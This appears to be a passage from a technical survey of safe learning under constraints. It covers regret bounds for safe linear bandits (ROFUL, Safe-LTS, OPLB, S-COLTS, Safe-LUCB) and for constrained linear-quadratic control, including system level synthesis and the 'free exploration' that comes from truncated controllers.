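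Hutchinson and colleagues prove in this way that the regret of ROFUL is of order $d\sqrt{T}/c$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the best known order in $T$ even without a constraint, but the constants are large. With ten dimensions, $c = 0.5$, noise of variance 1 and a 5% failure probability, the theorem guarantees a positive total reward only after about 3.5 million rounds, even if the best action earns 1 per round.

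Learning which direction is best can add much less regret than learning how far to go in it. If the best direction beats every other by a fixed gap, Hutchinson and colleagues show that ROFUL picks a wrong one only about $\log^2 T$ times. A variant that is given the gap then has regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}/c$, without the factor $d$. The remaining $\sqrt{T}$ is the loss from the one-drug example, where the learner already knows the direction and stays below the limit by a shrinking margin.

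### Optimism over the pessimistic set

Other algorithms search only the pessimistic set and compensate with a larger bonus for uncertain rewards. They choose the action in that set that maximizes $\hat r^\top x + \kappa\,w(x)$, where $\kappa = 1$ gives the usual optimistic reward. This can work because the learner estimates $r$ and $\gamma$ from the same actions, so a direction with an uncertain constraint also has an uncertain reward.

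The necessary size of the bonus follows from scaling back the best safe action $x_*$. Its worst-case toxicity is at most $c + 2w(x_*)$, so the action $\alpha x_*$ with $\alpha = c/(c + 2w(x_*))$ lies in the pessimistic set. The value that the learner assigns to it is at least $\alpha\,(r^\top x_* + (\kappa - 1)\,w(x_*))$. Optimism holds if this is no less than the best achievable reward $r^\top x_*$, which requires

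$$(\kappa - 1)\,w(x_*) \ge \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) r^\top x_* = \frac{2\,w(x_*)}{c}\; r^\top x_* .$$

The error $w(x_*)$ cancels, so the fixed value $\kappa = 1 + 2\,r^\top x_*/c$ is enough in every round. This matters because the learner may never play $x_*$ and so cannot count on a small error there. With a best reward of 1 and $c = 0.5$, $\kappa = 5$, so the learner has to multiply the usual bonus by five.

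*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to a randomised algorithm, Safe-LTS. The algorithm adds random noise, enlarged by the factor $1 + 2LS/c$, to the reward estimate, where $L$ bounds the length of the actions and $S$ the length of $r$ and $\gamma$. It then plays the action in the pessimistic set that is best under the perturbed estimate. Its regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, the same as for Thompson sampling without a constraint. In simulations with four dimensions and 10,000 rounds, its regret also grew at the same rate as that of ordinary Thompson sampling given the full safe set.

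In the same experiments, a learner that searched the pessimistic set with $\kappa = 1$ generally did poorly. A learner with the enlarged bonus did better than Safe-LTS on many problems but worse on one. Hutchinson and colleagues later proved that an enlarged bonus of this kind gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$, so the poor result on that problem was probably due to the short run or the approximations in the simulation.

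In 30 random trials for each of two ranges of the limit $c$, ROFUL had lower regret on average than the enlarged bonus when $c$ was between 0.25 and 1. For smaller $c$, the averages were similar, and ROFUL's regret varied more. ROFUL probably did better in the larger range because the learner must fix $\kappa$ in advance from worst-case bounds, while the factor $\rho$ approaches 1 as the data come in.

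*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) applies optimism over the pessimistic set to a different constraint. The learner chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to each action, and only the policy's expected cost must stay below the limit $c$. The learner knows a safe action with cost $c_0 < c$. Instead of shrinking another action, it can lower the probability of taking it and take the safe action the rest of the time. The algorithm, OPLB, has regret of order $d\sqrt{T}/(c - c_0)$. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Linear Bandits with Safety Constraints* (Amani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends safe linear bandits to a network of learners who exchange data with their neighbours. The regret is again of the same order as without the constraint.

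According to *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025), the exact optimistic search is NP-hard for most of these algorithms, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Efficient approximations raise the regret by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Safe-LTS avoids this search but still has to optimise over the curved boundary of the pessimistic set.

Their own algorithm, S-COLTS, needs only linear constraints, apart from those that define the available actions. It randomly perturbs the estimates of both $r$ and $\gamma$, finds the best action for the perturbed problem, and then scales that action back towards a known safe one. With independent noise for each constraint, any one constraint could rule out a good action, and in simple experiments with such noise the algorithm chose useful actions less often as the number of constraints grew. S-COLTS therefore draws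 a single random vector, scales it to the uncertainty in each direction, adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from every constraint estimate. With a fixed probability, the best safe action then appears both safe and at least as rewarding as it really is.

### When actions do not reveal their own safety

The scaling argument works only if the learner can measure the constraint along the action it plays. Amani and colleagues study a problem where it can't. Their learner minimises a loss $\mu^\top x$ subject to $\mu^\top Bx \le c$, knows the matrix $B$ but not $\mu$, and observes only the loss. Playing $x$ therefore provides information about $\mu$ in the direction $x$, while the safety of $x$ depends on $\mu$ in the direction $Bx$. For example, if $B$ swaps the two coordinates, an action along the first axis measures $\mu_1$ but its safety depends on $\mu_2$, so repeating the action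 gives the learner no information about whether it is safe.

The Safe-LUCB algorithm therefore explores first. If the learner knows that $\mu$ has length at most $S$, it also knows that every action with $\|Bx\| \le c/S$ is safe. Safe-LUCB plays random actions from this set for $T'$ rounds to estimate $\mu$ reasonably well in all directions, and then uses optimism over the pessimistic set with $\kappa = 1$.

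If the best action satisfies the limit with a margin $\Delta$ and the learner knows $\Delta$, it only needs to explore for a number of rounds proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors. After that, the pessimistic set contains the best action, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. If the best action lies on the limit, the pessimistic set excludes it, which adds about $1/\sqrt{T'}$ to the regret in each round after $T'$ rounds of exploration. The exploration rounds add their own regret, and balancing the two gives total regret of order $T^{2/3}$, as it did for the robust controller.

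Amani and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ could be improved when the best action lies on the safety limit. Moradipari and colleagues observe that their own proof gives $\sqrt{T}$ when $B$ is the identity matrix, because playing an action then measures that action's safety. In their later paper on reward floors, they state that a modified form of their optimistic algorithm achieves order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ in the setting of Safe-LUCB.

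### What slack costs

The slack $s$ is the margin by which the known safe action satisfies the constraint. For the zero action, $s = c$. The quantity $g$ is the best safe reward minus the known safe action's reward. The bounds have the following orders, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size of the parameters.

| Algorithm | Measures the constraint | Regret |
|---|---|---|
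| Safe-LUCB, best action on the limit | no | $(T/s^2)^{2/3}$ |
| Safe-LTS | yes | $(1 + 1/s)\,d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| OPLB | yes | $d\sqrt{T}/s$ |
| ROFUL | yes | $d\sqrt{T}/s$ |
| S-COLTS | yes | $(1 + g/s)\,d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |

A lower safety limit leaves less slack, which raises Safe-LUCB's regret bound in two ways. Each error in estimating the constraint adds more regret, and the learner must explore with smaller actions, which provide less information. When the limit is already low, halving it multiplies the bound by about 2.5.

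The bound for S-COLTS reflects that scaling back loses less reward when the safe action is a good one. If the safe action earns only 0.1 less than the best action and has a slack of 0.1, the factor is 2, while $1/s$ is 10. The learner doesn't need to know the slack in advance, but it has to play the safe action for on the order of $1/s^2$ rounds to estimate it.

It is less clear how much of this extra regret is unavoidable. For a bandit with $K$ separate actions, Pacchiano and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{KT}/s$, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of $\sqrt{KT}$ and $1/s^2$. With four actions, a slack of $s = 0.1$ and a million rounds, the upper bound is 20,000 and the lower bound is 2,000, ignoring constants. The lower bound therefore leaves open whether the factor $1/s$ has to multiply $\sqrt{T}$ or whether slack matters only early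 in the run. In their simulations with four actions, regret grew as they lowered the limit.

Gangrade and Saligrama cite a result that on every problem either the regret or the total violation of the limit grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, if gains in some rounds cannot offset losses in others and safety margins cannot offset violations. Regret of at least this order therefore seems unavoidable for a learner that never breaks the limit. If small violations are acceptable, the learner needs no known safe action, and on some problems its regret can grow as slowly as $\log^2 T$ while the violations add up to order $\sqrt{T}$.

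### Two isolated actions

A linear reward and a linear constraint are not enough for any of this. Consider a learner with only two actions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The learner knows that the first has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0. The second has a reward of 1 and a cost of either 0.4 or 0.6. The cost limit is 0.5.

Suppose the learner must stay safe for the whole run with probability 95%. If the second action's cost is 0.6, the probability that the learner ever plays it must be at most 5%. The first action provides no information about the second, so until the learner plays the second action, the data look the same as they would if its cost were 0.4. So if the cost is 0.4, the learner also has at most a 5% chance of ever trying the second action, even though it is the better one. Its expected regret over a million rounds is then at least $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 475{,}000$,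 and it grows in proportion to $T$. No algorithm that meets the safety requirement can avoid this, because the learner can only find out the second action's cost by playing it.

Now suppose the learner can also play fractions of the second action. Five sixths of it has a cost of 0.33 or 0.5, which is safe in both cases, and its reward of 0.83 is higher than the first action's. With noise of variance 1, about 600 measurements distinguish the two cases at two standard errors. If the cost of the full action turns out to be 0.4, the learner can then play it, and the measurements will have added about 100 to its regret.

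A set of actions is star-convex around a point if it contains the straight line from that point to every action in the set. Every convex set is star-convex around each of its points. Line segments that leave the origin in different directions form a set that is star-convex around the origin but not convex, as do the two drugs that the trial could not combine. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the set of available actions is star-convex around zero. If $c$ is positive and $\gamma$ has a known maximum length, a short enough action in any available direction is safe from the first round, and the learner can use linearity to extend what it measures there to the whole segment. For a set made of finitely many segments, they also give an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}/c^2$, which is an improvement in high dimensions if there are few segments and the limit is not too low.

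The policies of Pacchiano and colleagues let the learner try isolated actions by choosing between actions at random. Their learner could play the second action with probability 5/6 and the first otherwise, which keeps the expected cost at or below 0.5 in both cases. But if the second action's cost is 0.6, the learner exceeds the limit in about five rounds out of six. That may be acceptable when only the average cost over many rounds matters, as with spending, but not when each round is a different patient.

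Star-convexity helps only if the constraint has slack. If the limit is $\gamma^\top x \le 0$, scaling down an action with $\gamma^\top x > 0$ never makes it safe. The learner then cannot safely try any direction where $\gamma^\top x$ might be positive, even though the action set contains arbitrarily small actions in that direction.

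## Why did the first safe algorithms for constrained LQR learn more slowly?

The safe learner that Li and colleagues analysed in 2021 has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million steps, compared with 1,000 for the best unconstrained learners. The extra regret comes from the margins the learner keeps from its limits and from the noise it adds to its inputs to get data. Unlike a bandit learner, it also has to account for how its inputs change the state, because the state determines which inputs will be safe later.

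### Two safe controllers and an unsafe switch

In control, past inputs and disturbances affect the current state, whereas in the drug trial one patient's dose had no effect on the next patient's limit. A controller that is safe when it starts from states it would have reached itself can therefore be unsafe when it takes over from another controller.

Suppose the system $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$ has noise uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, and must keep its state between −3.5 and 3.5 and its input between −2 and 2. If the state starts at zero, a gain of 0.5 keeps the state within 3.46 of zero and the input within 1.73, while a gain of 1 keeps both within 1.73. Each controller is therefore safe on its own for every noise sequence. But if the learner uses the gain of 0.5 until the state reaches 3.4 and then switches to the gain of 1, its next input is −3.4, far below the limit of −2.

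A gradual change avoids this. If the learner raises the gain by 0.05 at each step for ten steps, the input never exceeds 1.98 in size, regardless of the noise. The higher gains shrink the range of the state, so by the time the gain reaches 1, the state is too small to cause a violation.

A learner has to change controllers whenever better estimates show that another one has a lower cost. Even a learner that runs one experiment and then settles on a final controller has to switch once.

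### Choosing the response instead of the gain

Constraints also make it harder to compute a good controller. Under a fixed gain $K$, the disturbance from $k$ steps ago contributes $(A - BK)^{k-1}w_{t-k}$ to the state. A limit on the state therefore constrains the powers of $A - BK$, and the set of gains that satisfy it is generally not convex.

System level synthesis avoids this by treating the closed-loop response as the thing to choose. If the state starts at zero, any linear controller, including one with memory, produces states and inputs of the form

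$$x_t = \sum_{k \ge 1} \Phi_x(k)\,w_{t-k}, \qquad u_t = \sum_{k \ge 1} \Phi_u(k)\,w_{t-k} .$$

The matrices $\Phi_x(k)$ and $\Phi_u(k)$ describe how the state and the input respond to a disturbance $k$ steps later. They must agree with the dynamics:

$$\Phi_x(1) = I, \qquad \Phi_x(k+1) = A\,\Phi_x(k) + B\,\Phi_u(k) .$$

*System Level Synthesis* (Anderson, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) explains that this condition is exact. Every linear controller's responses satisfy it, and for any stable responses that satisfy it, there is a linear controller that produces them.

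For the gain 0.618 in the example, the state responses are 1, 0.382, 0.146 and so on, and the input responses are −0.618, −0.236, −0.090 and so on. The largest possible state is 1.73 times the sum of the absolute values of the state responses, or $1.73 \times 1.618 = 2.80$. The average cost is the sum of the squares of all the state and input responses, which is 1.618. In terms of these responses, the limits are linear once the absolute values are written out, and the cost is quadratic, so standard convex solvers can handle the problem.

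### Experiments under a robust controller

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, extend this method to a system that the learner knows only roughly. The learner starts with estimates of $A$ and $B$ and bounds on their errors, and proceeds as follows:

1. Design a controller that satisfies the limits for every system within the error bounds, with room for added input noise of a chosen maximum size.
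2. Run that controller with the noise and record the states and inputs.
3. Estimate $A$ and $B$ again by least squares.
4. Design a new controller that is robust to the smaller errors and needs no added noise.

The robust design uses the fact that a controller designed for the estimated system, when applied to the true one, produces the planned response to a modified disturbance. The error bounds limit how large that disturbance can be. Suppose the estimates in the example are $a = b = 1$ and each could be off by up to 0.05. With a gain of 0.618, the modified disturbances can be about 15% larger than the real ones, which raises the largest possible state from 2.80 to 3.22. If the limit is 3, the learner cannot verify that this gain is safe until both error bounds are at most 0.025.

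The added noise takes up the same room. Even if the learner knew the system exactly, the gain 0.618 and the limit of 3 would leave room only for input noise of up to 0.12. Less noise means slower learning. Dean and colleagues prove that after $N$ steps the estimation error is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d_x + d_u}{N}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the controller. Here $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_\eta$ are the sizes of the disturbances and the added noise. If a tighter limit halves the noise, the experiment has to run four times as long to reach the same accuracy.

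The second main result bounds the cost of the final controller $\hat K$. Write $J$ for the square root of the average cost, $K_*$ for the best safe linear controller that knows the system, and $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ for the errors in the estimates. Once the errors are small enough,

$$\frac{J(\hat K) - J(K_*)}{J(K_*)} \le 4\sqrt{2}\,(1 + M)\,\bigl(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B\|K_*\|\bigr)\|\Phi_x^*\| + M .$$

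The first term grows in proportion to the errors, and more quickly if disturbances strongly affect the state under the best controller. The number $M$ is the relative increase in cost when a controller that knows the true system must obey limits tightened by margins that grow with the errors. $M$ is zero for small enough errors if the best controller stays away from its limits, but positive for any nonzero error if it operates at a limit.

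In the paper's simulations, the system had a position and a velocity, both limited to between −8 and 8, and the initial estimates could be wrong by 0.1. The learner improved its estimates while operating safely, and it could add less noise when the state limits were tighter. The stricter limits that define $M$ were impossible to satisfy at estimation errors of 0.05 or more, but at errors of 0.03 or less they barely raised the cost. In this example, accuracy mattered mainly for finding any controller with enough margin.

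This method is offline, as Li and colleagues describe it, although some later papers credit it with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The paper bounds the estimation error and the final controller's cost, but not regret. Its authors leave online learning to future work because it would require analysing what happens when the controller changes, and probably also bounding $M$ more precisely. The $T^{2/3}$ bound belongs to an earlier robust method for LQR without constraints, by some of the same authors, which may explain the confusion.

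### Policies that react to past disturbances

Li and colleagues update the controller repeatedly during a single run, without ever restarting the system. Their learner uses disturbance-action policies, which set the input to a weighted sum of the last $H$ disturbances:

$$u_t = \sum_{k=1}^{H} M[k]\,w_{t-k} .$$

The weights $M[k]$ are the input responses from system level synthesis, cut off after $H$ steps. The learner doesn't measure disturbances directly. If it knew $A$ and $B$, it could compute each disturbance afterwards as $w_t = x_{t+1} - Ax_t - Bu_t$. Instead, it uses its estimates of $A$ and $B$ in this formula and clips the result to the known range of the noise. The clipping prevents errors in the estimates from ever pushing an input past its limit.

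The cut-off works only if old disturbances fade from the state on their own. Li and colleagues assume that the learner knows one fixed gain that stabilizes every system it considers possible, and that the policy adds its input to that gain's. In the example, a gain of 1 works. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the closed-loop factor is between −0.4 and 0.4, so at most about a millionth of a disturbance remains after 15 steps. The memory $H$ therefore only has to grow like $\log T$.

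For a fixed policy, the state responses are a linear function of the weights plus a constant. Every limit on the state or input then becomes a bound on a sum of absolute values. The policies that satisfy all the limits form a polytope, a convex set with flat sides. The learner searches this polytope by quadratic programming, which takes polynomial time.

To allow for what it doesn't know, the learner replaces each state limit $d$ by $d - \varepsilon$, with the margin

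$$\varepsilon = c_1\sqrt{d_x d_u}\;r + c_2\sqrt{d_u}\;\bar\eta + c_3\,\rho^{H} + c_4\sqrt{d_x d_u H}\;\Delta .$$

The first term covers errors in the estimated system, whose confidence set has radius $r$. The second covers added input noise of size up to $\bar\eta$. The third covers disturbances older than the policy's memory, which fade at a rate $\rho < 1$. The last covers policy changes of up to $\Delta$ per step. Among the policies that meet the tightened limits, the learner picks the one with the lowest cost under its current estimate. It therefore uses certainty equivalence for the cost but plans for the worst case on the constraints.

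### How the learner changes policy safely

The last term in the margin comes from *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints* (2021), an earlier paper by three of the same authors. The present state depends on the inputs from the last $H$ steps, so whether it satisfies a limit depends on all the policies the learner used in those steps. Checking only the present policy is not enough, as the switch from the gain 0.5 to the gain 1 showed. The paper proves that a sequence of policies is safe if each policy differs little from the one before and satisfies the limits with a small extra margin, proportional to the size of the changes.

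That paper assumes a known system, with costs that may change adversarially from step to step. Its learner adjusts the policy by small gradient steps, so the policy automatically changes slowly. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the best safe linear controller in hindsight. So the need to change policy slowly does not by itself lead to regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

If the system is unknown, new data change the learner's estimate of it, which changes the polytope of policies that the learner can verify as safe. The new polytope may not contain the old one, even when the confidence set has shrunk, because the estimate at the centre of that set has also moved. Some policies on the straight line from the old policy to the new one may lie in neither polytope.

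Li and colleagues therefore send the learner through an intermediate policy that lies in both the old and new polytopes. The learner moves in a straight line to this policy in small steps, then continues in a straight line to the new policy. Because the polytopes are convex, the first segment stays inside the old polytope and the second inside the new one. The first segment takes at least as many steps as the policy's memory length, so that the effects of earlier policies have time to fade.

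This only works if the two polytopes overlap. Li and colleagues guarantee this by requiring that some policy initially satisfies the tightened limits with room to spare. If the margins for noise, memory and policy changes never grow and the first new estimate is accurate enough, that policy remains in every later polytope. The learner can then always find an intermediate policy, and the optimisation always remains feasible.

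The complete algorithm works in episodes, each of which doubles the total running time. At the start of an episode of T steps, the learner moves to a policy that leaves room for noise and explores for T^(2/3) steps. It then estimates the system again and moves to a policy without added noise for the rest of the episode. In an episode of 524,288 steps, it explores for about 6,500 steps, or 1.2% of the time. The inputs always stay within their limits, and the states stay within theirs as long as every confidence set contains the true system, which holds with a probability that the designer chooses.

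### What a margin costs at a binding limit

Suppose that in the example the state must stay between −2 and 2, with no limit on the input, and that the learner knows $a = b = 1$. The gain 1 keeps the state within 1.73 of zero at an average cost of 2. A better policy leaves part of each disturbance in the state for one more step:

$$u_t = -x_t + m\,w_{t-1}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x_{t+1} = w_t + m\,w_{t-1} .$$

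The largest possible state is $1.73\,(1 + m)$, and the average cost is $2 - 2m + 3m^2$. Without the limit, the learner would raise $m$ to 1/3. With the limit, it can only raise $m$ to 0.155, where the average cost is 1.762. No linear controller can do better under this limit, even one with a longer memory. The best fixed gain, 0.866, has an average cost of 1.782.

With a margin of 0.1, the learner has to keep the state within 1.9, and the average cost rises by 0.072. With a margin of 0.05, it rises by 0.033. Halving the margin roughly halves the extra cost because the cost curve still slopes downwards at a binding limit, where only the limit keeps the learner from going further. At the unconstrained optimum, the curve is flat.

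The margin is proportional to the estimation error. If the estimates are $a = b = 1$ and each could be wrong by $\nu$, the learner in this example needs a margin of about $4.3\,\nu$. For $\nu = 0.01$, the margin raises the cost per step by about 0.028. In the unconstrained problem, an error of this size raises the cost per step by less than 0.0004.

The learner also needs accurate estimates at the start. In the same example, the gain 1 is safe for every possible pair of parameters only if both errors are below 0.067. At an error of 0.05, this gain leaves room for input noise of up to 0.065. The earlier assumption that $a$ and $b$ lie between 0.8 and 1.2 would be far too weak. When the initial estimates are too poor, Li and colleagues suggest exploring first with a controller already known to be safe, if there is one, and starting their algorithm once the estimates are good enough.

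*Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints* gives a general bound on how much a safety margin can raise the lowest achievable cost. When every side of a polytope moves inwards by $\varepsilon$, the lowest cost inside it rises by at most a constant times $\varepsilon/s$, where $s$ is the slack of some policy that satisfies the constraints. The regret bounds for bandits also grow as the slack shrinks.

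### From the margin to the rate

Ignoring constants, a learner that explores until its error is $\nu$ and then keeps a matching margin adds about $\nu$ per step to its regret, or $T\nu$ over the run. To reach that error with noise of a fixed size, it needs a number of exploration steps proportional to $1/\nu^2$, and each of them adds a constant amount. Altogether,

$$\text{regret} \approx T\nu + \frac{1}{\nu^2} .$$

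This is the same sum as for the robust controller without constraints, so the best $\nu$ is again of order $T^{-1/3}$ and the regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the learner should stop exploring at an error of about 0.01. If it explored only as much as the best unconstrained learner, it would stop at an error of about 0.03, and exploration would add about 1,000 to the regret but the margins would add about 32,000.

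The best unconstrained learners had $T\nu^2$ in place of $T\nu$, so the difference in the rate comes entirely from how much regret the remaining error adds.

Margins also change the best way to add noise. Without constraints, a learner can add small noise throughout the run, because the regret the noise causes and the information it provides both grow with the square of its size $\eta$. At a binding limit, the learner also needs a margin for the noise, which adds about $\eta$ to the regret at each step. Small noise then provides less information per unit of regret, so the learner does better to explore briefly with larger noise and then stop.

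For comparison, Li and colleagues calculate the regret if their learner never stops adding noise. The error after $T$ steps is then about $1/(\eta\sqrt{T})$, and the regret per step is about $\eta + 1/(\eta\sqrt{T})$. Choosing $\eta = T^{-1/4}$ minimizes this and gives total regret of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 over a million steps. The noise-free phase in each episode reduces the total to order $T^{2/3}$.

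The theorem's dependence on dimension is much worse than in the unconstrained case. With $k$ limits in total, the bound is of order

$$\bigl(d_x^2 d_u^2 + d_x^{5/2} d_u^{3/2}\bigr)\sqrt{d_x d_u + k}\;\,T^{2/3} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a system with 12 states and 4 inputs, and an upper and a lower limit on each, the factor in front of $T^{2/3}$ is about 56,000. The corresponding factor in front of $\sqrt{T}$ was 14 for the best unconstrained algorithm. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how much of this factor reflects the algorithm's behaviour and how much comes from the proof.

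The benchmark is the best safe linear controller with a fixed gain, but Li and colleagues expect similar bounds against linear controllers with memory. Their bound also holds against a well-known form of robust model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead at each step and leaves room for disturbances. The long-run average cost of this form equals that of a safe linear controller, so it cannot beat the benchmark. However, it can start safely from states further from zero, whereas the learner has to start close to zero.

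### Is this the price of safety?

The $T^{2/3}$ theorem gives an upper bound on the regret of one algorithm. It doesn't show that every safe learner must have this much regret, and Li and colleagues list lower bounds as future work.

The proof's bound is also loose when no limit binds. If the limit in the example is 3, the gain 0.618 already keeps the state within 2.80, so a margin below 0.2 adds nothing to the cost. Estimation error should then increase the cost in proportion to $\nu^2$, as in the unconstrained problem. But the proof bounds this increase by a multiple of $\nu$ in every case, so it gives $T^{2/3}$ here too.

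Even when a limit binds, a loss proportional to $\nu$ leads to $T^{2/3}$ only because the learner has to add noise to get information. In the bandit with one drug, regret stayed at order $\sqrt{T}$ because every dose also provided information about the limit. By the same rough count, a controller whose errors in both $a$ and $b$ fell like $1/\sqrt{t}$ during normal operation, without added noise, would have a regret of about 2,000 over a million steps. Schiffer and Janson, as well as Hutchinson and colleagues, have since proved regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ for constrained LQR.

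## Can obeying the constraint itself provide exploration?

In one dimension, obeying the constraint can provide exploration. A safe learner must correct its input whenever its usual choice would carry the expected state past a limit. These corrections break the fixed ratio between input and state that makes it impossible to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately under a linear controller. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" in their 2024 paper, where they prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for noise large enough to push the state to the limits often. Their 2025 paper, published at the 2026 Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference, extends the result to all noise distributions with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

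### Correcting a linear controller where it breaks a limit

A truncated linear controller applies $u = -Kx$ as long as the expected next state stays within its limits. Otherwise it chooses the input that puts the expected next state exactly on the limit:

$$u = \begin{cases} -Kx & \text{if } D_L \le (a-bK)x \le D_U,\\[2pt] (D_U - ax)/b & \text{if } (a-bK)x > D_U,\\[2pt] (D_L - ax)/b & \text{if } (a-bK)x < D_L. \end{cases}$$

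The gain $K$ can take any value between $(a-1)/b$, where the closed-loop factor is 1, and $a/b$, where it is 0. Every controller in this class satisfies the constraint with certainty. The class includes every safe linear controller, because these never need a correction. The best truncated controller therefore has a cost no higher than that of the best safe linear controller.

Suppose that $a = b = 1$, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the expected next state must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. As before, the only safe linear controller has gain 1 and an average cost of 2. A truncated controller with gain 0.618 corrects its input only when the state is more than 1.309 from zero, because $0.382 \times 1.309 = 0.5$. Its average cost is about 1.65, and truncated controllers with other gains barely improve on that.

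Asymmetric limits make the linear benchmark weak even when the noise is bounded. Suppose the noise is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, and the expected next state must stay between −0.5 and 5. To respect the lower limit, a linear controller needs a gain of at least 0.776, which gives an average cost of 1.69. A truncated controller can keep the gain at 0.618 and correct its input only near the lower limit, for an average cost of about 1.63. The unconstrained optimum is 1.618, so the constraint raises the linear controller's cost by about eight times as much as the truncated controller's.

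### What a corrected input reveals

In the earlier Gaussian example with limits of ±0.5, the gain 0.618 would give an input of −1.236 when the state is 2. The expected next state would then be 0.764, which is above the limit. The truncated controller instead applies −1.5, which makes the expected next state 0.5.

The system $(1.309, 1.5)$ looks the same as the true one under the gain 0.618. From the state 2, both give 0.764 after the input −1.236. After the input −1.5, the system $(1.309, 1.5)$ predicts $1.309 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 1.5 = 0.368$, while the true value is 0.5. Noise hides this difference of 0.132 in any single step, but averaging over many such steps reveals it.

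An uncorrected step measures only $a - 0.618b$. The corrected step at a state of 2 measures $2a - 1.5b$, or $a - 0.75b$ after dividing by 2. These two measurements determine both parameters. Corrected steps alone would also be enough, because their ratio of input to state varies. At a state of 3, for example, the input is −2.5 and the step measures $a - 0.83b$ after dividing by 3.

Without truncation, the gain 0.618 leaves the state more than 1.309 from zero on about 23% of steps. Truncation keeps the state slightly closer to zero, so the truncated controller corrects the input on about 21% of steps. With this much variation, the standard error of the estimate of $b$ after $t$ steps is about $12.4/\sqrt{t}$. The learner therefore needs about 2,500 steps to distinguish the two systems at two standard errors. After a million steps, its error in $b$ is about 0.012, compared with about 0.03 for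 the best unconstrained learners.

The amount of information depends on the limits. With limits of ±1, the controller corrects its input on fewer than 2% of steps, and the standard error is almost four times as large. But tighter limits do not always help. If both limits were zero, the controller would have to cancel the whole state at every step. It would then be the linear controller with gain 1, and the data would again determine only one combination of $a$ and $b$.

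### Why the benchmark pays for the exploration

The truncated controller's corrections deviate from the unconstrained optimum, and by Liu's formula they raise the average cost by about 0.036 per step, or 36,000 over a million steps. But the benchmark is subject to the same limits and makes the same corrections, so this added cost cancels out of the regret.

A learner that doesn't know the system must be more cautious, and the effect of this caution does not cancel out. Suppose the estimates are $a = b = 1$ and each could be off by $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At a state of 2, the input must satisfy $1.05 \times 2 + 0.95u \le 0.5$, so the learner applies −1.68 instead of the −1.5 it would apply if it knew the estimates were exact. This brings the true expected state to 0.32, which is further below the limit of 0.5 than necessary. Over the whole run, this caution raises the cost by about $0.8\,\varepsilon$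 per step when $\varepsilon$ is small.

A loss proportional to the error led to regret of order $T^{2/3}$ in the algorithm of Li and colleagues, whose learner had to add noise to reduce the error. Here the error keeps shrinking during normal operation. If $\varepsilon = C/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, the total loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{0.8\,C}{\sqrt{t}} \approx 1.6\,C\sqrt{T} .$$

A learner that allows for three standard errors in each parameter has $C \approx 37$, so its caution adds about 59,000 to the total cost over a million steps, which is less than 4% of the benchmark's total cost.

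By the same rough count, a learner that explores with added noise, then stops and keeps a fixed margin, would have regret of about 50,000 over a million steps, so the better rate makes no difference over that span. Each corrected step gives little information, so it takes many of them to match a short period of deliberate exploration. Over a hundred million steps, the learner that explores through these corrections would have regret of about 0.6 million, compared with 1.1 million for the one that adds noise.

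### From warm-up to branch

The information is free only if the state keeps reaching the region where the controller needs corrections. With bounded noise it may do so rarely or never. The algorithm in the 2025 paper therefore starts with a short experiment and uses the result to choose between two strategies:

1. For $\sqrt{T}$ steps, apply a known safe controller and add or subtract $1/\log T$ from its input, decided by a coin flip.
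2. Estimate $a$ and $b$ by least squares, and compute the best unconstrained gain for the estimate.
3. Check how often that gain could break a limit. If the largest possible noise would carry the state past the point where corrections begin by no more than a multiple of $T^{-1/4}$, use the gain for the rest of the run. Correct the input only where it would be unsafe for some system within the error bounds.
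4. Otherwise, work in rounds that double in length. In each round, estimate the system again and choose a system within the new error bounds. Apply the best truncated controller for that system, and move each input, where necessary, to the nearest one that is safe for every system within the bounds.

For a million steps, the warm-up takes 1,000 steps and there are about ten rounds. Unbounded noise always leads to step 4.

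In step 4, the learner chooses the system whose best truncated controller has the largest closed-loop factor, rather than simply using the least-squares estimate. A larger factor makes the expected next state reach the limit sooner, so the learner starts correcting at states closer to zero. In the example with errors of up to 0.05, it would choose $(1.05, 0.95)$. With that system's best unconstrained gain, the closed-loop factor is 0.407, so corrections begin at a state of about 1.23 instead of 1.31. Choosing the system this way prevents the learner from getting stuck with an estimate under which it expects few corrections, makes few, and so never gets the data to improve the estimate. Like the safety margin, it worsens performance by an amount at most proportional to the error.

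This learner favours the system that requires it to correct its input most often, whereas an optimistic learner does not. It optimises the controller only for that system.

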